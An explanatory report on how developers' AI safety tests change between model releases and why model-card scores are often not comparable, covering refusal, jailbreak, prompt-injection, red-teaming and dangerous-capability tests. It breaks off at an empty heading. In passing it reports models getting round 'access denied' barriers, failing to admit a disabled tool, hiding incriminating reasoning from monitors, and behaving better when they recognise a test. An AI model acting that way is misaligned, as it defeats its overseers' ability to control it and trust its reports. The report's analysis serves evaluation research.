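# Changes to AI safety tests between model releases, and whether model cards can be compared over time

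## What model cards report and how safety tests are built

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Developers publish one with most major releases. Cards for the most capable ("frontier") models are longer and usually called system cards, but this report uses "card" for both. Researchers, policymakers and customers read successive cards to judge whether models are getting safer, and developers encourage this by comparing each new model with the previous one.

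OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a typical case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about the launch, including that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios. The alignment claim is based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The claim about higher-risk scenarios is based on difficult requests from real use and from people who set out to provoke bad answers. Another point on the list is unfavourable to Astra, which is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. "Safer" here means that the model did better on most of a long list of measurements, and how reassuring that is depends on how OpenAI made them.

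### From a two-page record to a system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. They had in mind systems that classify images or text, and they worried that faults were discovered only after release, as when commercial face-analysis software was found to make far more errors on darker-skinned women. A card would state the model's version, intended uses, test data, performance measures and results for separate groups of people. The test data should include datasets that outsiders could obtain and use.

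One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards already compares a model with its predecessor. It shows how versions 1 and 5 of a toxic-comment detector performed on the same artificial sentences. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the groups more evenly. Because both versions were tested on the same sentences with the same measure, the improvement came from the detector and not from a change in the test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not.

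Cards for frontier models have outgrown that format. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, an article for the newsletter Free Systems, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards among them average about 30,700 words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers weapons-related biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful requests, users' wellbeing, political bias, behaviour as an autonomous agent, and alignment. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reserves "system card" for disclosures about a whole system, often several models and other components working together. A developer can test either the bare model or the product with its filters switched on, and the two can give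 quite different results.

### The kinds of safety test

In a refusal test, the developer sends the model requests that it should decline or handle with care, and counts the acceptable responses. Developers pair these tests with a set of innocent requests, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

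A jailbreak test uses requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The source of the attacks can bias such comparisons. Attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would get past GPT models, so the older models' low scores partly reflect how the prompts were selected, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not merely learned the patterns of the attackers it was trained against.

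Many of these tests report an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced behaviour the developer wants to prevent. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for robustness, tested Astra with instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working. It estimated a success rate over 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5% for Astra, against 27.0% for Sol. If an attack works one time in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

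Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures, unlike a fixed jailbreak set, which only replays attacks already collected. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes two human forms of it. In one, crowdworkers chatted with a pair of models, tried to provoke them and picked the less harmful reply. In the other, specialists in national-security threats probed for dangerous knowledge. The crowdworkers' results varied with their creativity and motivation, and Anthropic called the specialist kind "more art than science". In automated red-teaming, another model plays the attacker. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers adjust their approach after each answer, and the model under attack passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. Attackers also improve between releases, so a model could have become more robust even if the success rate stays level from one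 card to the next.

Dangerous-capability tests, run by the developer or an outsider, measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, so a higher score is more worrying. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which their safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2). To test Opus 5.5 on automated AI research, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, gave it five tasks over ten business days of access. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's best performance. If they make too little effort,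 the model scores low and may appear safer than it is.

Tests of conduct measure what a model does unprompted during ordinary work. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that needs web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the model fails to admit the problem in its final message. In another, the model runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for these tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

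### The parts of one refusal test

A test protocol is everything that determines how a test produces its score. Even a simple protocol has many parts. The table lists those of Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's refusal test at the front of the Astra card. The entry on reasoning effort comes from OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, which describes the company's general practice for safety tests.

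| Part of the protocol | OpenAI's setting | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Conversations representing hard cases from real use, built around requests that existing models handled poorly | Harder or easier cases move every model's score |
| Content policy | OpenAI's safety policies define a disallowed response | A stricter rule turns passes into failures |
| Grader | Applies the policy to each response | A lenient grader passes answers that a strict one would fail |
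| Scoring rule | Share of responses and actions that the policies allow | Counting every message, and not just the last, gives another figure |
| Safeguards | Off | Filters stop some failures before they reach the user |
| Reasoning effort | Lowest setting that users get | More thinking can alter the response |
| Model version | Latest version of each older model | The older model's score can differ from the one at its launch |
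| Repetition | Some variation between runs | A small difference may be chance |

Each row is a place where a change can enter between one card and the next, and the effects can be large. The Astra card gives an example from a different test, in which models carry out office tasks in realistic software. Without written instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, Sol caused a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Adding this one paragraph of text reduced the gap between the models from about 15 percentage points to 5. If one card had reported Sol's rate without the instructions and the next card its rate with them, the rate would have appeared to fall by more than half even though the model had not changed. Anthropic found the same effect in cyber tests, where Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus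 4.7 without safeguards and about equal to it with them.

Trivial formatting changes can also affect scores. Anthropic found that writing the options as (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge.

### Silent, announced and explained changes

How much a reader can do about a change depends on what the developer discloses. A silent change appears in no published document. An announced change is one the developer mentions without saying exactly what changed or how much it affected the scores. An explained change is one the developer describes, along with its effect on the scores.

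In the Astra card, OpenAI announces that policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time, and warns that readers should generally not compare its new results with scores from earlier cards that the table leaves out. The warning is honest and useful, but readers can't tell from it which of these details changed since the last card, or whether the changes helped the new model.

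In the same card, OpenAI explains how it adjusts scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions. The test tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI subtracts points for each 500 characters beyond 2,000 and credits shorter answers in the same way. It states the size of the deduction and reports every score with and without the adjustment. On the main version of the test, GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails by 56.5 to 58.3 after it. Because OpenAI explains the rule and reports both sets of scores, readers can see that the adjustment changes which model comes out ahead and judge whether it is fair.

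Nobody can count silent changes directly, but if a test setting isn't disclosed, it can change without readers knowing. *A reporting layer*, an online record of more than 134,000 evaluation results, finds that 78% leave out at least one detail of the test's set-up, usually the maximum output length or the settings that control how a model picks its words. Outsiders reported 92% of those results, so the figure describes evaluation in general better than it describes developers' safety cards.

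### Why developers change their tests

Many changes have good reasons. The most common is probably saturation, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because recent models had nearly saturated an older set of refusal tests. On one test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra now resists such attempts 99.99% of the time, so the test could show almost no improvement in its successor.

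Test questions can also leak into training data, and this becomes more likely the longer a fixed set stays in use. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares the problem to an unproctored exam with the same questions every year. Models can come across answers during the test too. In the Claude Opus 4.6 model card, Anthropic describes extending a blacklist to remove leaked answers and rerunning eleven problems, of which the model still solved eight.

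Other tests are faulty. Anthropic found mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, and a bug in a public version of a test for social bias. Graders also make mistakes, and correcting them changes scores that were wrong. When a developer revises its content policy, it changes which responses pass. OpenAI, for instance, holds its models to stricter limits with users under 18 than with adults, so a response can pass under one set of rules and fail under the other. Methods of misuse change too, and for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to reflect new ones. A developer that kept all its old tests would have consistent records, but they would cover things that no longer matter.

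But the developer has an obvious interest in good results, because it sells the model. It also writes most of the tests, runs them, and chooses which results to publish. This can distort the results even if no one is dishonest, because people look harder for faults in a disappointing score than in a welcome one. Anthropic has described how some of its own models scored 0 on a bias test, where 0 means no bias. Staff thought this was progress until a colleague who had helped build the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they found that the models were not. Someone would presumably have checked sooner if the score had been bad.

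A changed test is not by itself evidence of bad faith, though. Developers may change a test to fix a flaw or to make their model look better, and they do publish unfavorable results. Anthropic's card reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and OpenAI listed Astra's reduced monitorability among its headline findings. Readers need to know how much a change in the test moved the scores, which they can learn only if the developer explains the change.

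Tests shared by several developers would give readers a check on any one developer's choices, but Campsie and colleagues found few such tests in the 22 cards they studied. Two releases can each come with extensive tables yet share almost no results that can be compared directly. Even when both report the same benchmark, the developers may have used different reasoning effort, different subsets of the tasks or different software around the model. Some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and xAI published nothing extensive for any Grok model before Grok 4.6. The article does not fault labs for writing their own tests, since they often do so when the old ones miss the risks they care about, but it notes that harder replacements interrupt comparisons between releases. The accompanying website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers, and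 16 of the models are from OpenAI and Anthropic. For most safety claims, then, the closest available comparison is the same developer's previous card, and the developer controls the test protocol for both.

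## Finding what changed in refusal tests and red-teaming

Anyone with two successive cards from one developer can find many of the changes by going through them test by test:

1. List the tests in each card, along with the developer's description of each one.
2. Match the tests by name, then check whether the developer renamed, merged or dropped those without a match.
3. For each matched pair, compare the prompts, the grader, the metric and the baseline, which is the older model that the developer chose for comparison.
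4. Look for an older model that has a score in both cards. If one version of a model gets two clearly different scores under the same test name, the test has probably changed.
5. Mark each difference as silent, announced or explained.

Comparing descriptions can miss changes, because developers copy sentences from one card to the next and a description can stay the same while the test changes. The fourth step doesn't depend on what the developer chose to disclose, and it reveals the most in OpenAI's cards.

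### OpenAI's move to a harder refusal test

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on two tests of disallowed content. OpenAI called the standard test "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it soon. Its replacement, the Production Benchmarks, is harder and uses multi-turn conversations. OpenAI ran GPT-5 and its predecessors on both, so for one release readers had scores from both tests for the same models.

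Three months later, OpenAI left the standard test out of its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The table compares these two cards with two OpenAI cards from October 2026: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to those models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The 2026 entries follow those cards' section headings.

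| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-6 update, October 7, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra, October 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disallowed content | Yes | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| Production Benchmarks | Yes | Yes, with two new categories | "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts" | "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts" |
| Users under 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject, four scores | StrongReject, one score | Multi-turn attacks | "Jailbreaks", no test named |
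| Prompt injection | Browsing, tool calls and coding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health | No | Two categories of the Production Benchmarks | MentalHealthBench and simulated users | MentalHealthBench and simulated users |

The Production Benchmarks are the only named test that seems to appear in all four cards. OpenAI uses the same heading for them in its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but a reader who matched tests by heading alone would miss them in the last two. The two October cards also differ from each other, though they are only 19 days apart. Terra's card has a section on harmful requests to agents, as Astra's did in September, but the October 7 update does not.

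OpenAI also changed how it described the prompts. In the GPT-5 card, it called them representative of production data. By GPT-5.1, it called them representative of *challenging examples* from production data, built around cases that existing models handled badly. Such prompts put the models whose failures went into the test at a disadvantage, as do the Astra card's jailbreak prompts, which attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models.

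OpenAI created two new test categories, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot), for an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, and then ran them on the August version too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports mental health scores of 27.3% for the August version and 92.6% for the October version. Much of the gain may be real, since more than 170 mental health experts worked with OpenAI on the update. But the test conversations were chosen because existing models did badly on them, so the August version was always likely to score badly.

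On the harder test, OpenAI reported "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking compared with GPT-5 Thinking: from 81.5% to 74.7% on harassment, from 88.3% to 83.9% on hate and from 90.6% to 89.5% on sexual content. The score for sexual content involving minors fell from 95.3% to 90.1%, a bigger drop than on hate, though OpenAI didn't single it out in its commentary. These declines probably wouldn't have shown up on the standard test, which is saturated.

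The choice of baseline can decide whether a release looks like progress. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories, but it did worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI published both comparisons and acknowledged the declines. The baseline also mattered in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on gore, above the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant (60.4%) but below the June version (82.7%). OpenAI used the June version as its baseline and so reported gore as an exception to otherwise comparable results.

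### One model with two scores

OpenAI published the October addendum and the GPT-5.1 card 16 days apart. Both contain Production Benchmarks scores for the same two dated versions of GPT-5 Instant, but many of the scores differ.

| Category | August 15 version: October card | August 15 version: November card | October 3 version: October card | October 3 version: November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
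| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 68.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 96.6% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 86.2% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 25.1% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 78.3% | 83.4% | 86.2% |

On emotional reliance, the August version scored 18 points higher in the second card, although it was supposedly the same model. As a result, the improvement from August to October shrank from 47 points to 30. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't state how many conversations each category contains, but with 60 per run, chance would produce an 18-point gap only about one time in 25, and with several hundred it almost never would. On the image tests that both cards include, the scores of these two versions differ by no more than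 2 points.

OpenAI had warned in October that the two new tests "may evolve over time". In November it described them only as the tests introduced in October and mentioned no change. It also, without comment, merged two hate categories and added a category for violence. Under the definitions used here, these are silent changes, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the prompts, the grader or something else changed the emotional-reliance score.

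OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, also gives new scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 Thinking scores 99.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 98.7%, so the newer model is no safer on this measure. But GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 86.0% in November 2025, and a reader who compared that older score with GPT-5.6 Sol's would wrongly credit the newer model with cutting failures from 14% to about 1%. OpenAI runs the latest versions of its older models, so a later version of GPT-5.1 Thinking may account for part of the rise in its score.

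The July card also has a note on changed categories. OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped. GPT-5.1 Thinking's merged score is 80.8%, which is between its earlier scores of 74.7% and 83.9%, as expected from a merger. OpenAI also renamed "violence" to "gore" and called this "a naming change, not a change in the underlying evaluation", but GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell from 93.0% on violence to 80.0% on gore. The note could still be accurate if the test, the grader or the model changed at a release in between, but a reader relying on it would expect the two scores to match. The note leaves out self-harm, which went from two categories to one. A simple merger can't explain the new self-harm score of 92.6%, because it is lower than both old scores (95.8% and 95.0%).

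By July, OpenAI was warning readers against comparing scores across cards. The GPT-5.1 card had no such warning, although some of its scores had changed a lot in two weeks.

A change in test method can prevent comparison even when the developer discloses it. Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often it will break content rules in ordinary use by having it answer past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI published such a forecast for GPT-5.5, but then changed its method so much that a fair check of the forecast against the model's behavior after release was not feasible. OpenAI disclosed this and promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

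### The adapted StrongReject test

StrongReject is an academic jailbreak test from 2024. In OpenAI's adaptation, the tester inserts a known jailbreak into a request from the refusal tests, and the usual graders judge the answer. Higher scores are better. OpenAI reported results from this adaptation in three model cards over about three months.

| Card | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | GPT-5 Instant, October 3 |
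|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, four categories | 99.5–99.9% | – | – |
| October 2025, four categories | – | 92.6–96.7% | 95.7–98.1% |
| November 2025, one figure | 97.4% | 68.3% | 85.0% |

In November, OpenAI replaced the four category scores with a single figure. That alone can't explain the drop to 68.3%, because the August version scored at least 92.6% in every category, and no weighted average of those scores could be lower than that. The test must have become harder. OpenAI may have begun inserting the jailbreaks into requests from the Production Benchmarks instead of the easier standard set, which it had just stopped reporting. However, its description of the method is almost the same in all three cards and doesn't mention a change.

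This unannounced change made OpenAI's progress harder to see. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 97.6% on the November test, slightly above the August version's scores in the October card, but the August version scored only 68.3% on the November test. For the Thinking models, comparing across cards suggests a decline, from at least 99.5% for GPT-5 to 96.7% for GPT-5.1, but on the November test the two are within a point of each other.

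By July 2026, OpenAI's jailbreak section used the multi-turn test instead, which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. The results can't be converted into a StrongReject score. The new test is also very sensitive to grader errors. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, a model that never complies will still fail about 22% of the time at 50 attempts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), so correcting the grader could look like a large gain in safety. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that both the model and the grader must be robust when there are many attempts. It called the results "directional rather than definitive" and expected comparisons between models to change as it improved the test.

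OpenAI handled the retirement of two prompt-injection tests better. In the Astra card, it named both tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", and said it had retired them because recent models had saturated them. Readers can check this for the first test in the August update, where every model scored at least 99.8% on attacks through connectors.

### Google's differences between models

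For its automated content-safety tests, Google reports only the percentage-point difference between the new model and an earlier one, not the scores themselves. The baseline is Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and Gemini 3 Pro in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro against 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −10.4 | +0.10 (non-egregious) |
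| Multilingual safety | +0.2 (non-egregious) | +0.11 (non-egregious) |
| Image-to-text safety | +3.1 (non-egregious) | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 (non-egregious) | −0.08 |

A plus sign in these results seems to mean different things in different rows. For tone, a footnote confirms that a plus is an improvement. In the three safety rows a plus seems to mean more violations, even though Google describes the numbers as increases or decreases in "performance". Google attaches "non-egregious" only to plus signs in those rows, and uses the same idea when it discusses losses. It also concludes that Gemini 3 Pro is safer overall, which would be odd if −10.4 were a decline. Google colours improvements green and regressions red, but anyone who copies the table as plain text loses the colours.

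If this reading is right, two of the three safety measures got worse at each release, mostly by very little. Yet Google said in both summaries that the new model outperformed the old one on safety and tone. Google's staff reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. That is reassuring about severity, but Google doesn't say how many responses they reviewed or what share were false alarms.

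The difference between two violation rates also doesn't show how high either rate is. A fall of 10.4 points could take a model from 12% violations to 1.6%, or from 50% to 39.6%, and these would call for very different reactions. In 2025, Google reported declines of 4.1% on text and 9.6% on images for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are hard to judge for the same reason.

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google says that it has refined its graders and updated its query sets, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. It is unclear whether this describes a new change, because the Gemini 3 Pro card contains the same passage word for word. Google may have revised the tests again between November and February, or it may have copied the paragraph. Two nearby footnotes also suggest copying. The one on tone still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline, although the column heading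 names Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the one on row order refers to a card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tone figure is probably a comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, as the heading indicates, but the card leaves this uncertain.

Suppose that Google ran both models on the same version of the tests each time. Then each difference is a sound same-test comparison. It is still a mistake to add the differences up across releases. The violation rates below are invented:

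| Model | Old test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9% |
| B | 6% | 15% |
| C | 11% | 12% |

When the developer releases B, it uses the old test and correctly reports a fall of 4 points from A. It then revises the test, perhaps adding kinds of request that B handles badly. When it releases C, it correctly reports a fall of 3 points from B. C is worse than A on both tests, by 1 point on the old one and 3 on the revised one, but a reader who adds the two reported falls would conclude that C is 7 points better. The sum is wrong because it leaves out the jump in B's rate, from 6% to 15%, when the test changed. Readers would have seen that jump if the developer had published the rates themselves, but they would still need both models' results on one test to compare C with A.

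### Comparing red-teaming campaigns

Red-teaming has no fixed set of prompts to compare, so readers have to look at who did the testing, how long they spent and what they were trying to make the model do. Developers often disclose too little of this information.

Google's red-teamers are specialists from outside the model's development team. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind widened their scope to cover problems beyond its strict content policies. They found no egregious concerns, and safety under the content policies was "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported performance similar to Gemini 3 Pro's but did not say whether the wider scope still applied. Neither model card gives the number of testers, their hours or the number of failures they found. Finding no egregious concerns is weaker evidence of safety if the testers had to cover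 the wider scope in the same number of hours.

The missing hours matter because the number of failures found depends on how long testers look. If one campaign finds ten jailbreaks in 1,000 hours and the next finds ten in 4,000, each jailbreak took four times as much work to find, but a reader who had only the counts would see no progress. A developer that cut its testing from 4,000 hours to 1,000 could also report fewer jailbreaks for a model that was no more robust.

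OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum contains no red-teaming results. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tested safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. Expert humans and external testers took part, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. Figures in later cards can be compared with this one only roughly, since a better attacking model can find more in the same number of hours.

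For Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The replays can show whether old fixes still hold, but good results were expected because OpenAI already knew about those attacks and had worked to block them. The new rounds are a better guide to attacks nobody has seen yet, but their results are hard to compare with those of earlier campaigns because the attackers have improved. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test partly avoids this problem by running the same attackers, which OpenAI had kept out of training, against both Astra and earlier models. Astra withstood these attackers better than the earlier models did.

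## Finding what changed in dangerous-capability tests

Developers compare the result of a dangerous-capability test, such as a score or an expert's judgement, with a capability threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to keep developing it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

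Developers sometimes add safeguards before the evidence is clear. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. This level adds filters for weapons-related conversations and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

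Many of these tests can only rule a danger out. The developer picks tasks that are easier than the dangerous work and sets a cutoff score. A model that scores below the cutoff probably can't do the dangerous work, but a model that scores above it may or may not be able to, so the developer has to find other evidence.

Two successive cards can both report that a model is below the threshold, but that result can mean different things because the developer may have changed the test, the elicitation or the threshold. To check, readers can compare the evidence each card cites for its conclusion, the computing budget, tools and model versions used, and the wording of the policy that applied on each card's date.

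### From task scores to staff judgement

Anthropic's model cards show how much the evidence for one conclusion about automated AI research can change. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It tested Claude Opus 4 mainly on automated tasks with cutoffs fixed in advance. On one set of 42 hard software problems, a model had to solve more than half on average to pass, and Opus 4 averaged 16.6. In a pilot risk report that summer, Anthropic (2025) again put Opus 4 below the threshold.

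| Card | Main evidence on automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Task scores below fixed cutoffs |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Task scores near the cutoffs, plus a staff survey |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Staff survey |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Overall comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Comparison with human researchers and with the trend in acceleration |
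| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | Whether the model could substitute for researchers, and whether AI had doubled the pace of development |

By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the cutoffs, so Anthropic also surveyed staff who used its coding tool heavily. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic still published the scores but expected to drop the tests, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it.

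METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also relied on the survey, and found that the results gave little information about the overall level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample size alone is a serious limitation, because if one in six staff disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would contain no dissenters about 5% of the time.

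METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which a reader could not tell from the shared conclusion.

Outside testers were also running out of tasks hard enough to replace the saturated ones. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Drawing on other evidence as well, it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its task-based tests had begun to "saturate" and that it was less confident as a result,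 according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Anthropic's newer measures sometimes give conflicting results. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compared two of them for an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. Mythos 5 also scored below Mythos Preview on the substitution test, although it generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. If a developer switched from one of these measures to another between model cards, an advance could look larger or smaller than before, or even look like a decline.

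Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. In July, it based its risk assessment of Opus 5 partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed. For Opus 5.5, it reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. Such comparisons are reasonable for one release, but small differences can add up over many releases, so a developer needs to test a new model directly against the threshold from time to time.

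The September cards use different standards for AI research, although Anthropic published them three weeks apart. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends", which is weak reassurance if the trend is getting steeper. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a fixed standard, stating that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had produced consistent findings. But METR, which carried out such tests before the release, had noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

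### How much effort the testers made

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how one part of elicitation, the computing budget, affects scores. It had seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack two simulated networks. One attack, on a corporate network, had 32 steps. When the Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units in which models process text), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Getting this improvement takes no special skill, so anyone who can pay for the extra computing can do it.

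The Institute also compared models at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, a difference that comes from the models. If a later card reported 15 steps for a new model at 100 million tokens, the larger budget alone might explain the rise from 9.8, because a 59% gain would bring Opus 4.6 to between 15 and 16 steps.

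The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. In one of Anthropic's tests, models rewrite a piece of low-level code to make it run faster. With an experimental set-up, Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster, more than double its result with the standard set-up. Anthropic's cutoff, meant to represent 40 hours of expert work, was a speedup of 300 times, so the model passed only with the experimental set-up. Anthropic reported both results. If the model card had given only the standard one, the model would have seemed well short of the cutoff.

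Developers can also sell a model with settings they did not use in most of their tests. OpenAI (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra parallel computation. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk or the safeguards needed. A score for the ordinary setting may understate what customers can do, so it is worth checking which dangerous-capability tests include the stronger one.

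Some tests use a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Anthropic used one to measure how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. If a later model card gave results for the released model instead, the score could fall because the model refused more requests, even if it had become better at running such campaigns.

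Scores can also appear to change when a developer tests several checkpoints and reports the best result. Suppose six checkpoints are equally able, and each has a 40% chance of solving each of 42 problems. With one run each, the best of the six will score about 50% on average through luck alone. If the next card reports a single run of the released model, and that model is just as able, its expected score is 40%. The 10-point drop comes entirely from reporting a single score instead of the maximum. Averaging repeated runs of each checkpoint reduces this effect, but the checkpoints may also really differ, for instance because some had less safety training.

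The maximum is often the right figure for the developer's own decision, because it is cautious to assume that the released model can do whatever any version of it did. But the maximum isn't comparable with a score from the released model alone. A card that gave every checkpoint's score and marked the released one would support both the developer's decision and comparisons between releases.

### When the threshold moves

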